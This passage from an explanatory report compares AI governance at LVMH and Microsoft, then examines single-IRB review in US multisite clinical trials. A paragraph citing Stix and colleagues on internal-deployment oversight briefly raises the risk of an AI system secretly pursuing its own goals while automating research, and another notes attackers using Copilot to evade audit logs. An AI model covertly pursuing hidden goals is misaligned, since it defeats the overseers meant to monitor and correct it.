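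The last pattern was unclear responsibility. Strategy, risk, legal and engineering staff each oversaw part of the work, often from different teams or units. In a case like the launch invitations, an engineer might notice the age gap, a lawyer might know whether it was legal, and a project lead might be able to switch the tool off. Unless one of them has a duty to act, each may assume another will. This helps explain the missing escalation route and the patchy sharing of lessons at LVMH.

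Units seemed to follow the principles more consistently where someone was explicitly responsible for documentation, review or monitoring. But those units may also have had more experienced staff, and interviews cannot separate the two explanations. The paper also switches between discussing LVMH and decentralised organisations in general, so it is sometimes hard to tell which statements describe what the researchers saw.

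### The proposed three layers

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a framework with three layers.

| Layer | Who is responsible | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | The group | A charter, document templates, a checklist for finding high-risk uses, basic legal guidance and defined roles |
| Central advice and tools | Group-level experts | Testing software, training, simple reporting, and shared AI systems that serve as models of good practice |
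| Local implementation | Each business unit | Use of the tools, monitoring, self-assessment or internal review, and incident reports |

Every unit would follow a few core practices whatever the risk, such as documenting its models and recording where their data came from. Units could otherwise choose the tools that suited them. The paper advises companies to "prioritize visibility over control", meaning head office should know where the group uses AI, who evaluates it and how, without prescribing every step.

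For the launch invitations, the checklist might flag the tool as high-risk, central experts might suggest comparing age groups, and the unit would run the test and decide what to do. The framework gives no central body the power to overrule that decision. The framework would make procedures more alike, but two units could fill in the same template and still disagree about whether a gap between 10% and 4% was acceptable.

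The study did not test the proposal. The researchers did not compare units before and after adopting it, or units that used it with units that did not. Five of the nine authors worked at LVMH. This gave the researchers access to internal documents and staff, but it may also have favoured a design that kept the units independent. LVMH would be a good place to test the proposal because its units share many systems. Two units could assess the same system separately, with and without the new templates, and the researchers could count how often the two units agreed.

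### Ordinary review at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) described the company's approach as "federated" and "bottom-up", with strong oversight from senior leaders. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI leads work on the company-wide rules, the Responsible AI Standard. A vice president in each part of the business is accountable for following them. Within the product groups, employees called Responsible AI Champions help their colleagues apply the rules.

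Before a team releases a product or feature that uses generative AI, an employee answers a few factual questions. Software uses the answers to assign a risk level and a list of requirements. The team then identifies the risks, tests the product and adds safeguards, often with help from a champion. Even in an ordinary review, experts from outside the product team, drawn from across the company's responsible AI staff, review the results and can add requirements.

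The number of these reviews has grown quickly. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) reports more than 1,300 in 2024, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) puts the number at nearly 2,500 for the year to June 2026.

The opening questions resemble the 16 that agencies answer in New South Wales, and they depend just as much on honest answers. Microsoft has added quality checks to make sure products get the right level of review. It hasn't said how often those checks change a rating.

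Champions know their products and can raise a problem early, when it is easy to fix. However, senior leaders choose them from their own organisations, so a champion may have to question a launch that their own managers want. Employees have other ways to raise concerns, and Microsoft recently updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI.

### Sensitive uses and the central office

Employees must report some projects to a Sensitive Uses team in the Office of Responsible AI. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

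- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to health care might
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory might
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras with image recognition in public spaces might

In practice the team's remit seems somewhat wider than the three criteria. Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and schedule meetings for a user, qualified because it can act, a factor not included in the criteria. More than 30% of the cases in the year to June 2026 involved agents or similar systems.

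| Period | Sensitive-use cases | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | About 600 | 13 |
| 2023 | 300 | 25 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | About 550 | 31 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 | 38 |

Microsoft published the figures for 2023 and the latest year. The other two rows are approximate because they come from subtracting these figures from the company's running totals. The increase could reflect more AI projects, better reporting or broader use of the criteria. Nearly 30% of the latest cases were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in health care and life sciences.

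The Sensitive Uses team can set requirements beyond the ordinary rules, and it can consult a panel of specialists in areas such as human rights, privacy and security. Microsoft also prohibits some uses altogether. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company explained that the Office of Responsible AI defines a list of "restricted uses" and updates it periodically. When the European Union banned certain AI practices, such as social scoring, Microsoft added them to its restrictions. It also sent engineering teams a questionnaire to find existing systems that might break the new law, which a central body can do only if it knows which teams to ask.

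Most of the published cases concern products that Microsoft sells. In 2026 the company added to its Standard a chapter on AI applications from other suppliers, whether for its own employees or for users of its websites and products. Teams must assess how people will use the application, plan for incidents and record the deployment in an internal AI registry. They must also check whether the use is sensitive or restricted, and a restricted use cannot go ahead. When Microsoft's staff use its own products, the rules for developers apply instead.

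### A radiology tool and a police request

Smart Impression drafts the "impression" in a radiology report, the section that summarises the important findings and recommends what to do next. The tool went to the Sensitive Uses team because it used generative AI to support decisions about health care. The main concern was that a draft might not match the radiologist's findings. To meet the team's requirements, the developers left the feature off until a radiologist chose to use it. They also made it impossible to add a draft to a patient's record without the radiologist's approval.

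More than 100 radiologists tried the tool on 40,000 reports in a private trial. By the end of a later public trial, Microsoft found that radiologists accepted half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with no more than minor edits. Those figures show that many radiologists found the drafts useful, but they don't measure accuracy, because a radiologist who overlooks an omission will accept the draft. The developers did track specific errors, such as a missing location for a finding, but the company's account gives no error rates.

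Microsoft's review also can't determine how a customer will use a general-purpose product. In early 2025 the company obtained certification under an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covered how Microsoft managed Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, one of the two chat tools in the VA review, but not how VA's clinicians used it.

In an older case, the central reviewers refused a request. A law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how the request went through an earlier version of the process. An employee entered all three uses in a central system. A champion then assessed them with the Office of Responsible AI, and they referred them all to a working group of experts.

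The working group refused to support using the system at traffic stops, where a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest and conditions are hard to control. The customer then dropped that idea. The group allowed a trial version for the two prison uses, provided that people kept control of the system, the agency trained its staff, and the customer came back to Microsoft before extending the system to anything else. The technology was much the same in each case, so a single verdict on the tool would have either blocked the prison trial or allowed the use at traffic stops.

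### The outcomes that Microsoft does not publish

Microsoft publishes how many sensitive-use cases it handles, but not how many were approved unchanged, approved with conditions, refused, or withdrawn by their teams. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the police case was typical. A low refusal rate would still be hard to interpret, because teams may drop or redesign doubtful projects before submitting them.

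The company also doesn't report how long reviews take, how often two reviewers agree about the same case, or how often local facts supplied by a champion change a decision. The latest total works out at about nine cases a week, which could take days or months to review, depending on staffing.

The largest gap in what Microsoft discloses concerns the risks its reviews miss. In 2025 its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft sorts the cases by type but does not say how many involved products that had passed a sensitive-use review, or whether the reviewers could have found the faults. In one example, outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in an audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault, and a search of more than 90 million security logs found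 no evidence of harm to customers. Microsoft does not say whether a test before release would have revealed the problem.

Microsoft reported that every AI incident in 2024 involved deliberate misuse of a product rather than a malfunction or ordinary use. That is encouraging, but it covers only events the company knew about and considered serious enough to count as incidents.

Microsoft's accounts of its own use of AI have the same gap. Its human resources staff use Copilot to summarise employees' questions and draft replies, and an adviser checks each reply. The department handles 20% more cases than before, and 72% of its advisers use the tool each month. Microsoft does not say how often the drafts contain wrong advice, or how often an adviser catches it.

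### Who can stop a deployment

At LVMH, each business unit decides on its own AI projects. The group can advise, and it could presumably withhold a system its own teams had helped build, but the study describes no central power to block a unit's project. Under the proposed framework, head office would learn more about risky projects but would not gain the power to block them.

Microsoft's central office can rule out restricted uses and set conditions on sensitive ones, whereas the committee in New South Wales can only advise. It is less clear what happens when a powerful product group rejects a condition. In the older process, senior leaders decided the most novel and serious cases. This gave the central office a way to reach people who could overrule a product group, but those people were also responsible for the company's profits.

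### Who pays for delay

Neither company publishes the cost of its reviews, but the incentives are fairly clear. An LVMH unit decides whether to pause and test a model, and it bears the delay if it does. If it skips the test and causes a scandal, the damage may spread to other LVMH units. A unit acting in its own interest may therefore do too little review. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues warn that fast-moving product teams may give safeguards low priority when they have no audits or incentives to follow them.

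At Microsoft, a delay for central review can cost the product group sales but costs the reviewer nothing. This could make reviewers too cautious. It also gives product groups a reason to play down risks or, better, to bring reviewers in well before launch. The team behind Copilot for Security, an assistant for cybersecurity analysts, submitted its project early in development. A company could encourage this by publishing review times and promising faster decisions to teams that apply early.

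### How lessons travel

Some LVMH teams discussed unexpected results or incidents informally, but the group had no reliable way to share these lessons. Its shared systems partly solve this problem, because a central team can fix a fault once for every unit that uses the system. But an error in a shared recommendation model could also affect customers of many brands at once. The proposed framework would let units report when a group-level system did not suit them, and it recommends that units review one another's work.

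Microsoft has a more direct way to warn other teams. When staff confirm a fault in one AI service, they open "companion cases" for other services that use similar models. This supplies the warning that was missing in the example of the ten hospitals. Microsoft's engineers also look for themes across incidents and use them to change training, testing and policy. In the facial recognition case, the champion was supposed to check earlier decisions before asking for a new one, which should make similar cases more consistent. These measures work only for problems that someone has reported. Microsoft also doesn't publish how long a warning takes to reach other teams or how many companion cases uncover the same fault.

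### A working team and an overseeing board

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, propose a different division for companies that develop the most advanced AI and use it internally, sometimes before anyone outside has access. They recommend an Internal Deployment Team and a separate Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would together use technical monitoring and human review to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's safety and access rules. Both bodies would act for the whole company, so this division separates doing the work from overseeing it, rather than the centre from its local units. The separate board is useful mainly because a team under pressure to deploy may excuse its own mistakes, whereas local reviewers are useful for their knowledge of the site. Stix and colleagues are also concerned with dangers that reach well beyond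 any one site, including an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals while automating the company's research, and a company that gains enough power to threaten democratic institutions. A developer could adopt both divisions, with champions in its product groups and a board above its central team.

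## The US rule of one ethics board per study: effects on time and cost

LVMH and Microsoft do not publish how long their reviews take or what they cost. US medical research has better records, because researchers have timed ethics review both where each hospital did its own and where a single institutional review board (IRB) reviewed the study for all sites. In most of the results, the single IRB reached its own decision faster. The results differ on how much sooner the trial could start, and few include costs.

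### Which studies need a single IRB

Since 25 January 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, has required US sites in most of the multisite studies it funds to use a single institutional review board (IRB). The NIH issued a draft of this policy in December 2014 and the final version in June 2016. A similar requirement took effect in January 2020 under the revised Common Rule, a policy on human research that many federal departments share. This requirement covers research that those departments conduct or support, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cooperative Research* limits it to the part of a study that takes place in the United States.

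The Common Rule's single-IRB requirement has two exceptions, which Hurley sets out in *FDA Proposes New Rule on Cooperative Research to Harmonize with Common Rule*. One applies where a law, including tribal law, requires more than one IRB to review the study. The other lets the federal department supporting or conducting the research decide that a single IRB is not appropriate. *Single IRB Exception Determinations* lists two exceptions made by the US Department of Health and Human Services, one in November 2019 for certain research and one in October 2020 for the COVID-19 emergency.

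Neither rule covers drug trials that companies fund without federal support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates those trials, and in September 2022 it proposed a single-IRB requirement for them in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research*. A 2016 law had required the agency to align its rules with the Common Rule where practicable. FDA's impact analysis, *Institutional Review Boards*, predicted that the proposal would lower administrative and coordination costs.

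The FDA has not finalised the proposal. Its existing rule, *Cooperative research* (1981) in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows institutions to rely on another IRB's review but does not require it. In December 2026 the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a public-private partnership, still called the change a "potential expansion" in *New State Of Brief Explores the Future of IRB Review* (2026). The subject had come up again because of Operation TrialBlazer, a government programme to speed up clinical research. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) describes the agency's part in the programme.

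### What NIH promised and what its critics expected

Collins (2016), then NIH's director, argued for the policy in *NIH new policy single IRB for multi-site studies*. He wrote that a separate review at each site added time but generally did little more to protect participants, and that a single review would end the duplication and let research start sooner.

SACHRP, a federal advisory committee on research ethics, had already called a mandate premature in its April 2015 *Recommendations Regarding the Draft NIH Policy*. The committee believed that IRB review added little, if anything, to the time between planning a study and recruiting participants. A hospital's radiation safety, pharmacy, billing and contracts offices also had to clear a study, and a single IRB would not make them faster.

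SACHRP also thought the evidence was weak. To show that a single IRB cost less, NIH had cited one paper, from 2010, about a national board for cancer trials, not a hospital board that reviewed studies for other hospitals. The committee warned that combining one central review with local checks could become complicated enough to be less efficient than separate reviews. It asked NIH to fund research on the question first and, in the meantime, to encourage voluntary use with extra funding.

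The committee gave no figures for its claim about delay, but some exist. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research on 218 trials at a cancer centre and its affiliates, where IRB approval took less than a quarter of the start-up time. If the stages ran one after another, a board working twice as fast would have shortened the start-up by less than an eighth.

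A trial at 48 Department of Veterans Affairs facilities supports this. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* reports that most facilities required approval from a research and development committee before the IRB would review the study. The committee took most of the time, and the IRB took only another two to four weeks. Between the first and second phases of recruitment, the median time for a facility's approval fell from 255 days to 94. The researchers gave most of the credit to an experienced IRB specialist who had joined the coordinating centre. The facilities kept their own reviews throughout, so better paperwork can apparently save months without changing who decides. However, the rest of the team had also gained experience by the second phase.

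### How a hospital hands over its review

Once the institutions sign the reliance agreement, the reviewing IRB approves the study plan and a model consent form for all sites. Each relying institution supplies facts about its site, such as local law and how staff will recruit patients, and the IRB approves that site separately. The relying institution remains responsible for matters such as its staff's qualifications.

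Lawyers used to negotiate many of these agreements one study at a time. Regional and disease networks then wrote master agreements for their members, but a hospital in several networks had to track several sets of terms. *The SMART IRB platform* (Cobb, Witte and colleagues, 2019) describes how this led to a single national agreement, SMART IRB, which NIH funded from 2016.

An institution signs the SMART IRB agreement once and can then review one study on behalf of other institutions and rely on another institution's review for the next. This could save a lot of legal work, because 1,300 institutions would need 1,300 signatures instead of about 844,000 separate contracts to cover every pair, though most pairs would never run a study together. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 1,080 signatories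 in March 2023, and the total has since passed 1,300.

After signing the agreement, institutions still have to decide and record who will handle some duties, including reporting problems to federal agencies, carrying out audits and deciding how researchers may use patients' health information. A coordinator working with three different reviewing IRBs may have to learn three sets of procedures.

### Six sites and two clocks

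The clearest evidence for SACHRP's warning comes from an NIH network for research in reproductive medicine. *The efficiency of single institutional review board review* (2019) drew on three current and two past trials at the same six main sites. This design avoids the common problem that hospitals willing to hand over their reviews may be faster than others anyway.

With a single IRB, the mean time from submission to the board's first approval fell 64%, from 66.7 days to 24.0. But the mean time for the whole process rose, to either 111.2 or 123.3 days. The process continued after the single IRB had finished because every institution still required local approval of some components, commonly the wording of the consent form. These requirements varied considerably between sites.

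Suppose a trial team applies on 1 March. The single IRB approves the application on 25 March, but one hospital's research office does not clear the consent form until 20 June. The IRB can correctly report a review time of 24 days, although the hospital's researchers have waited 111. Across the network, about four-fifths of the wait came from outside the single IRB's review.

The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Five trials at six sites provide at most 30 site approvals, and the trials differed in their subjects and dates as well as in their reviewers. The 66.7 days also cover only IRB review. If hospitals in the older trials needed approval from other offices after IRB approval, the old process took longer than 66.7 days and the true increase was smaller.

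Under the single IRB, local institutions handled conflicts of interest, audits and staff changes. Some of the time still spent locally was therefore part of the design, and a faster central board could not have removed it.

### Thirteen sites against one

INVESTED, a multisite trial of two flu vaccine formulations, was used to test SMART IRB while SMART IRB was still in development. Thirteen sites agreed to give up their own reviews. *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* compares these sites with one that kept its own review, and with published averages.

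| | 13 relying sites | One site with its own review | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean days to IRB approval | 81 | 121 | 103 |
| Mean days to first enrolment | 126 | 149 | 169 |

The 121-day figure comes from one hospital. In Caligiuri and colleagues' data from California, approval times for multisite trials had a standard deviation of 62 days, so one site taking 40 days longer than average would be quite ordinary. The published averages cover more sites, but they come from other studies, which may have been harder to review.

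The table also shows a smaller version of the problem in the reproductive medicine network, where relying sites were 40 days ahead at approval but only 23 days ahead at first enrolment. If both times were measured from the same day, relying sites lost 17 days of their lead between approval and first enrolment.

The relying sites had volunteered, and staff reported the times and costs themselves in short surveys. The researchers acknowledge that they had few sites and no control group. Costs were higher than estimates for local review. The researchers had to use estimates because nobody had established what local review normally cost, so the size of any overrun depends on how accurate those estimates were. Of the people surveyed, 47% were satisfied or very satisfied with the new arrangement, and many said the change in institutional culture was difficult.

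### Larger comparisons

Goyal, Schibler and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance*, had far more data. They studied nine large heart trials coordinated by the Duke Clinical Research Institute, and their analysis of approvals included 2,225 North American sites. They measured time from when a site received the final protocol rather than from when it submitted its application, so their figures include the time spent preparing the application.

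| Trials that began enrolling in | Type of IRB | Share of sites | Median days to regulatory approval | Median days to first participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | Central | 20% | 92 | 203 |
| 2004–2007 | Local | 66% | 161 | 278 |
| 2008–2012 | Central | 59% | 71 | 196 |
| 2008–2012 | Local | 38% | 181 | 305 |

Over the whole period, sites with a central IRB took a median of 78 days to get regulatory approval, compared with 165 days for sites with a local one. The remaining sites had no record of which type they used. Between the two groups of trials, approval slowed at sites with local IRBs but became faster overall, because more sites used central IRBs and approval at those sites became faster.

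Here the lead at approval did last until the first participant joined, which took a median of 199 days with a central IRB and 287 with a local one. That 88-day gap is almost the same as the one at approval. This is the strongest evidence for NIH's promise, but review speed alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

A site cannot open until it has both regulatory approval and a signed contract. About half of the sites signed their contracts first and then waited a median of 30 more days for approval. Sites that obtained approval first waited a median of 46 more days for a contract. A faster IRB would typically have saved about a month at the sites still waiting for approval and nothing at those waiting for a contract. It could have saved more where contract talks did not begin until the IRB had approved the study, which Goyal and colleagues say is the practice at many institutions. But sites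 were not randomly assigned to a type of board, so those that used a central IRB may also have had simpler contracts or fewer internal committees.

The difference in review time is even larger in company-sponsored trials. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* (Hunter, Willson and colleagues, 2024) cites a retrospective comparison by Abbott and colleagues, in which IRBs acting for several institutions took 20% as long as local IRBs to reach a decision. Some of this gap could reflect the type of trial, because drug trials used shared review more often than device trials and had shorter IRB times in any case (a median of 48 days against 68). That difference is much too small to explain a fivefold gap. However, the 20% covers only the time to an IRB decision, and many academic hospitals add a local approval afterwards.

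Start-up stages can overlap. In the same data, the median time for IRB review was 20 days longer for device trials than for drug trials, and the median time for contracts was 33 days longer, but overall start-up took only 10 days longer.

### The first site pays for the others

Hunter and colleagues also followed a small company that wanted to test a monitoring device at four children's hospitals. Shared IRB review took 42 weeks for the first hospital and an average of four weeks for each later one. Local IRB processing at the four hospitals averaged 14 weeks.

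The benefit of shared review therefore depended on how many hospitals joined. With four, processing took 54 weeks (42 plus four for each of the other three hospitals), or 13.5 weeks per hospital, about the same as local processing. At the same speeds, the average would have been 7.8 weeks with ten hospitals and 23 with two. The company had to complete both shared and local processing, which together added an average of six and a half months per hospital.

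The main delays came from contract negotiations, which averaged 41 weeks, and budgets, which averaged 36. Much of this work went on at the same time as the reviews. These figures reflect one company's experience during the pandemic, so they cannot establish a normal start-up time, but they suggest why a small trial may benefit little from the rule.

Inexperience can also slow the first attempt. *Recruiting underrepresented individuals in a double pandemic* describes a trial in which the University of Pittsburgh acted as the single IRB, and approval took so long that the team postponed the start by two months, from July to September 2020. One institution asked for a change after it had handed over its review, which delayed recruitment there by seven weeks. Other institutions returned forms with errors and had to collect new signatures. Pittsburgh later reduced the delays by sending out forms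 with the standard answers already filled in.

*Stakeholder Reflections on Implementing the National Institutes of Health's Policy* (Corneli and McKenna) reports similar complaints from interviews about the NIH policy. An investigator wished their department had known from the beginning what the study needed from other sites. A study coordinator said nobody had an organisational chart to explain how the process should work. Others expected reviews to speed up as single IRBs became common.

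### Ten years of StrokeNet

StrokeNet, an NIH-funded network for stroke trials, has used a single IRB for longer. Its main single IRB is the University of Cincinnati's existing board, with a dedicated chair for stroke studies. The board approved its first StrokeNet trial in 2014. In *Ten years of Central IRB review*, Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026) call the arrangement a success. Most of them work at the University of Cincinnati.

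The network began with one reliance agreement for all its trials, after two rounds of comments from its regional centres. A site that had signed therefore did not have to negotiate again for its next stroke trial. The 25 centres took a median of 30 days to complete the agreement, and the first 161 trial sites took a median of 27 days. More than 800 sites eventually signed.

Some of the agreements were due to expire in July 2023, so in 2022 the network decided to replace them. Staff cut a list of 850 sites to 371 by removing duplicates and sites that used another reviewer. Of these, 211 agreed to use SMART IRB, and another 43 that could not or would not join it received the university's own agreement. The other 117 did not sign, mostly because they were not taking part in any StrokeNet study.

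The renewals took an average of more than 100 days. This is only roughly comparable with the original 27 to 30 days, which were medians, because a few very slow sites can pull up an average, but Linke and colleagues judged the renewals significantly slower. The legal terms don't seem to have been the main difficulty, as 247 of the 371 sites had already signed SMART IRB and needed only a letter recording how StrokeNet would use it. The requests went out long before the old agreements expired, so staff at the sites felt no urgency, and many of the listed contacts were out of date. No agreement lapsed before its replacement was ready, so the delay mostly took up staff time.

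StrokeNet also found that it had centralised too much. In a sample of ten sites from one trial, 29 of the 48 changes the single IRB approved concerned site staff. At that rate, a trial with 100 sites would send the IRB about 480 changes, around 290 of them about staff. The network returned most of this work to the sites, which now check their own staff's qualifications and manage their financial conflicts. The single IRB approves only the lead investigators and anyone who has declared a conflict. The ten sites may not be typical of the network, but the reproductive medicine network had also left staff changes to its sites.

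The university also replaced some open questions on its forms with tick boxes. Its first electronic system could not link a trial to its sites, so staff tracked the links separately until a new system arrived in 2019. That year the university trained all its review coordinators to handle stroke trials, which had previously gone to a dedicated team. Later, the board stopped asking each site for its latest signed consent form at the yearly review, because StrokeNet's data centre already checked the versions.

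These changes probably saved a good deal of work, but Linke and colleagues do not measure how much or compare the results with local review. They accept that approving a protocol may take longer at their board than at an independent IRB, one that doesn't belong to a research institution. They plan to analyse in detail how long individual sites wait for approval, which would best test the network's claim to be efficient.

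### Workload and slow committees

A central IRB can become a bottleneck, as in the queueing example. StrokeNet faced a version of this problem because a public university cannot always hire quickly when its workload rises. In 2020 the network decided to send some studies to an independent IRB, which now oversees four main trials and one related study. Each trial still has a single IRB, but the network no longer depends on one board.

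Caligiuri and colleagues looked for the causes of slow review in 807 trials that five University of California campuses approved in 2014. In a subset of 205 late-stage multisite trials, approval took longer at IRB offices where each employee handled more applications, and less time at offices where more employees held a professional certificate. Workload and training are features of an office, so this analysis effectively compares five offices, which could differ in many other ways.

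Three of the 15 committees reviewed 30% of the trials but accounted for 82% of the unusually long committee reviews. Their median review took 57 days, compared with 28.5 days at the other 12. If NIH's rule sends a trial to a slow committee, the delay affects every site, rather than the one site it would affect if each hospital used its own board.

Other required reviews, such as biosafety or billing, also affected approval time. At three campuses, 15% of trials needed three or more of these reviews, and the median approval took 58 days. At the other two, half the trials needed that many, and the median was 85 days. All five campuses worked under the same university policies, so some of the extra reviews may have come from reading the rules more strictly. A single IRB would not remove those reviews unless the campuses also changed how they read the rules.

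The campuses received monthly feedback on their data, and the median approval time fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third. Caligiuri and colleagues attribute this fall to the feedback. Part of it may be an artefact, because the study included only trials that a campus had both received and approved in 2014. Approval of a trial received in January could take 11 months and still count, while a trial received in September had to be approved within four. Slow reviews were therefore more likely to be missing from the later figures. The researchers also did not assess the quality of the reviews, and they note that a delay can be appropriate when a study needs revision.

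### Where the costs go

Under the old arrangement, a university usually paid for its IRB out of overheads, the general charge it adds to research grants. A single IRB may instead charge a fee for reviewing other sites, and the University of Washington's *Cost of Single IRB Review* tells the university's researchers to put such fees in the study's own budget. The lead site may also need more staff to coordinate the others. StrokeNet's original NIH award paid for its single IRB and for a liaison officer, but each study's budget now includes the cost of review.

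This makes review look more expensive even when the total cost falls. As an invented example, suppose ten hospitals each spend $2,000 of overheads on reviewing a trial, or $20,000 in all. A single IRB then takes over and charges $3,000 for the trial plus $1,000 for each site. The study's budget rises by $13,000, but the system as a whole saves $7,000 if the hospitals stop reviewing. If each hospital still spends $1,000 on local checks, the total is $23,000, which is $3,000 more than before. SACHRP had feared the second case, and the higher costs in INVESTED could fit either.

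Better software may not help much with the initial application. *Economic analysis of a single institutional review board data exchange standard* examined each task involved in single-IRB review at one institution to see what a common data format would save. The format would not have eliminated any of the tasks in the initial application.

### The missing baseline

NIH looked for a way to evaluate its policy only after the policy took effect in January 2018. That April, an NIH contractor invited proposals for an evaluation plan. The result, CTTI's *Evaluation Framework for the NIH Single IRB Policy* (2019), concluded that a definitive evaluation of the policy's direct effects was not feasible. There was no baseline for how efficiently local or single IRBs handled multisite trials. Some research networks had used single IRBs for years, and others had switched early to prepare for the rule,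 so simply comparing trials from before and after January 2018 would mix the two arrangements. NIH also lacked a full list of the institutions acting as single IRBs.

CTTI recommended an annual survey with standard definitions, in which institutions would record the IRB's review time and the time they spent on reliance agreements, messages between sites and entering data for other hospitals. This would have dealt with the problem of the two clocks, but it could not have recovered the missing data from before 2018, which SACHRP had asked NIH to collect while hospitals still had a choice.

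The FDA still has that opportunity because its requirement is not yet in force. It could ask sponsors now for the dates on which each site applied, received IRB approval, obtained its last local clearance and enrolled its first participant. If it then introduced the requirement for some kinds of trial a year before others, the later group would serve as a comparison group, which NIH never had.

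## Local review that continued under the US one-board rule

Sites in the reproductive medicine network spent most of their wait on steps outside the single IRB's review. Hospitals would have to take some of those steps no matter who did the ethics review, but others repeat the single IRB's work. The Common Rule makes the single IRB responsible for ethical review, but Hu, Holl and Raval (2022), in *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate*, point out that it does not stop a local IRB from also doing its own review.

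### Duties that stay with the institution

Each institution remains responsible for protecting the people in research at its site, even after it has handed over the IRB review. The lawyer Emily Chi Fogler explained this at a 2020 workshop held by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), recorded in HHS's *Practical and Ethical Considerations for Single IRB Review* (2020). A hospital can use a reliance agreement to give another institution the job of checking that a study follows state law. But if the law makes the hospital responsible, the authorities can still fine it for the other institution's mistakes.

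A hospital still needs to know which studies it is hosting, whether the investigators are competent, and whether it has the nurses, pharmacists and scanners that the studies require. According to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, hospitals often use the IRB's electronic application system for their other committees, such as radiation safety and biosafety. A researcher who no longer needs the local IRB's approval may therefore still have to fill in its form. Staff use the same form to work out what the single IRB needs to know about the site and to report how much research the institution conducts.

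One official told Corneli and McKenna that the IRB software was the only place where the institution described all its research. Researchers there were disappointed to learn that outside approval did not exempt them from using the local system. Some got the central board's approval first, and then a clinical unit asked for changes they could no longer make. Others went to the clinical unit first, then had to stop, upload every document to the central board's software, wait for its approval and return for an administrative check.

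Staff at the University of Utah went through each committee's work and identified the purpose of every question. Questions that the Common Rule required belonged to the single IRB, while those that mattered only to the university stayed local. Some questions, such as those about privacy, belonged to both.

### Necessary checks and duplicate review

In March 2022 SMART IRB, the programme behind the national reliance agreement, held a half-day video workshop on why the single-IRB rule was still causing problems. Sixty-three invited participants from 47 institutions attended, including regulators and staff of independent IRBs, along with 14 members of the SMART IRB team. They spent 90 minutes of the workshop in small groups.

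The participants accepted that relying institutions had to do some checks, but felt strongly that many did far more than necessary. Some institutions assessed the whole study against the federal criteria for approval, which is the single IRB's job. Others repeated the review required by the special rules for research on children.

| Work at a relying institution | Necessary or duplicate |
|---|---|
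| Checking that investigators are qualified and resources are available | Necessary |
| Running radiation safety, pharmacy and conflict-of-interest reviews | Necessary |
| Telling the single IRB about local laws, patients and usual treatment | Necessary |
| Assessing the study again against the federal criteria | Duplicate |
| Reviewing the whole consent form by the institution's own standards | Largely duplicate, although some local wording may be necessary |

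The workshop did not count how many institutions duplicated reviews, so it is better evidence that the problem was familiar than of how common it was. Corneli and McKenna's interviews, held soon after the NIH policy began, suggest that practice varied. One research administrator said their institution no longer did IRB reviews of these studies, only administrative checks. An official at another institution described an ethics review, along with a scientific one, to make sure the outside board's decision matched local policy. A study coordinator recalled telling colleagues at other sites that their study should not be going to a local board.

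Duplicate review can delay a trial. Hu and colleagues launched a study at 18 children's hospitals in 2019. None of the hospitals would act as the single IRB, so the team hired a commercial one, after receiving estimates of $85,000 to $140,000. Many hospitals still insisted on reviewing the protocol in parallel. They also had different policies on consent forms and electronic signatures, and approval took months longer than planned.

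One argument for letting the extra reviewers continue is that one of them may notice a risk that nobody else thought of. An official told Corneli and McKenna that this can happen when 14 IRBs examine a study, and that the warning then spreads to the other sites, but did not say how often it happened. Independent reviewers had the same advantage in the earlier example of ten hospitals. At the HHS workshop, Stephen Rosenfeld, who had worked at an independent IRB, said there was no evidence that either several ethics reviews or a single one protected people better. Holly Taylor, a bioethicist at NIH, said the field had no valid measure of how well IRBs protect people, which makes the question very hard to settle.

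A local IRB that finds a problem also has limited power to fix it. Hu and colleagues note that there is no formal process for resolving a disagreement with the single IRB. The hospital can negotiate and, if that fails, decline to take part. The University of Rochester has faced this choice over a much smaller problem than a missing risk, when some reviewing IRBs told it to accept their standard wording on compensation for injuries or pass on the study.

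The National Cancer Institute's central board, which dates from 2001, has had the longest time to deal with duplication. In its early years, many local IRBs did "mirror" reviews of the same studies, and the board's staff tried to keep the sites happy. The institute later audited the changes it had allowed to consent documents and found that most were unnecessary. It now requires sites in its trials to use the central board, has clarified the division of duties, and reports fewer mirror reviews. StrokeNet has sent its sites a memorandum telling local IRBs not to conduct a full regulatory review. In 2026, Linke and colleagues still listed unnecessary duplicate reviews among the barriers to efficiency.

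### Three tiers of reliance in the National Children's Study

Before the rule took effect, the National Children's Study, a large NIH study, let its sites choose how much review to give up. The study was meant to follow 100,000 children from before birth to age 21, but it never went beyond a pilot, which enrolled about 6,000 children between 2009 and 2014. By the time NIH offered the choice, an estimated 100 or more IRBs had reviewed some or all of the pilot's protocol. The protocol kept changing as the children grew, and each change led to another round of reviews.

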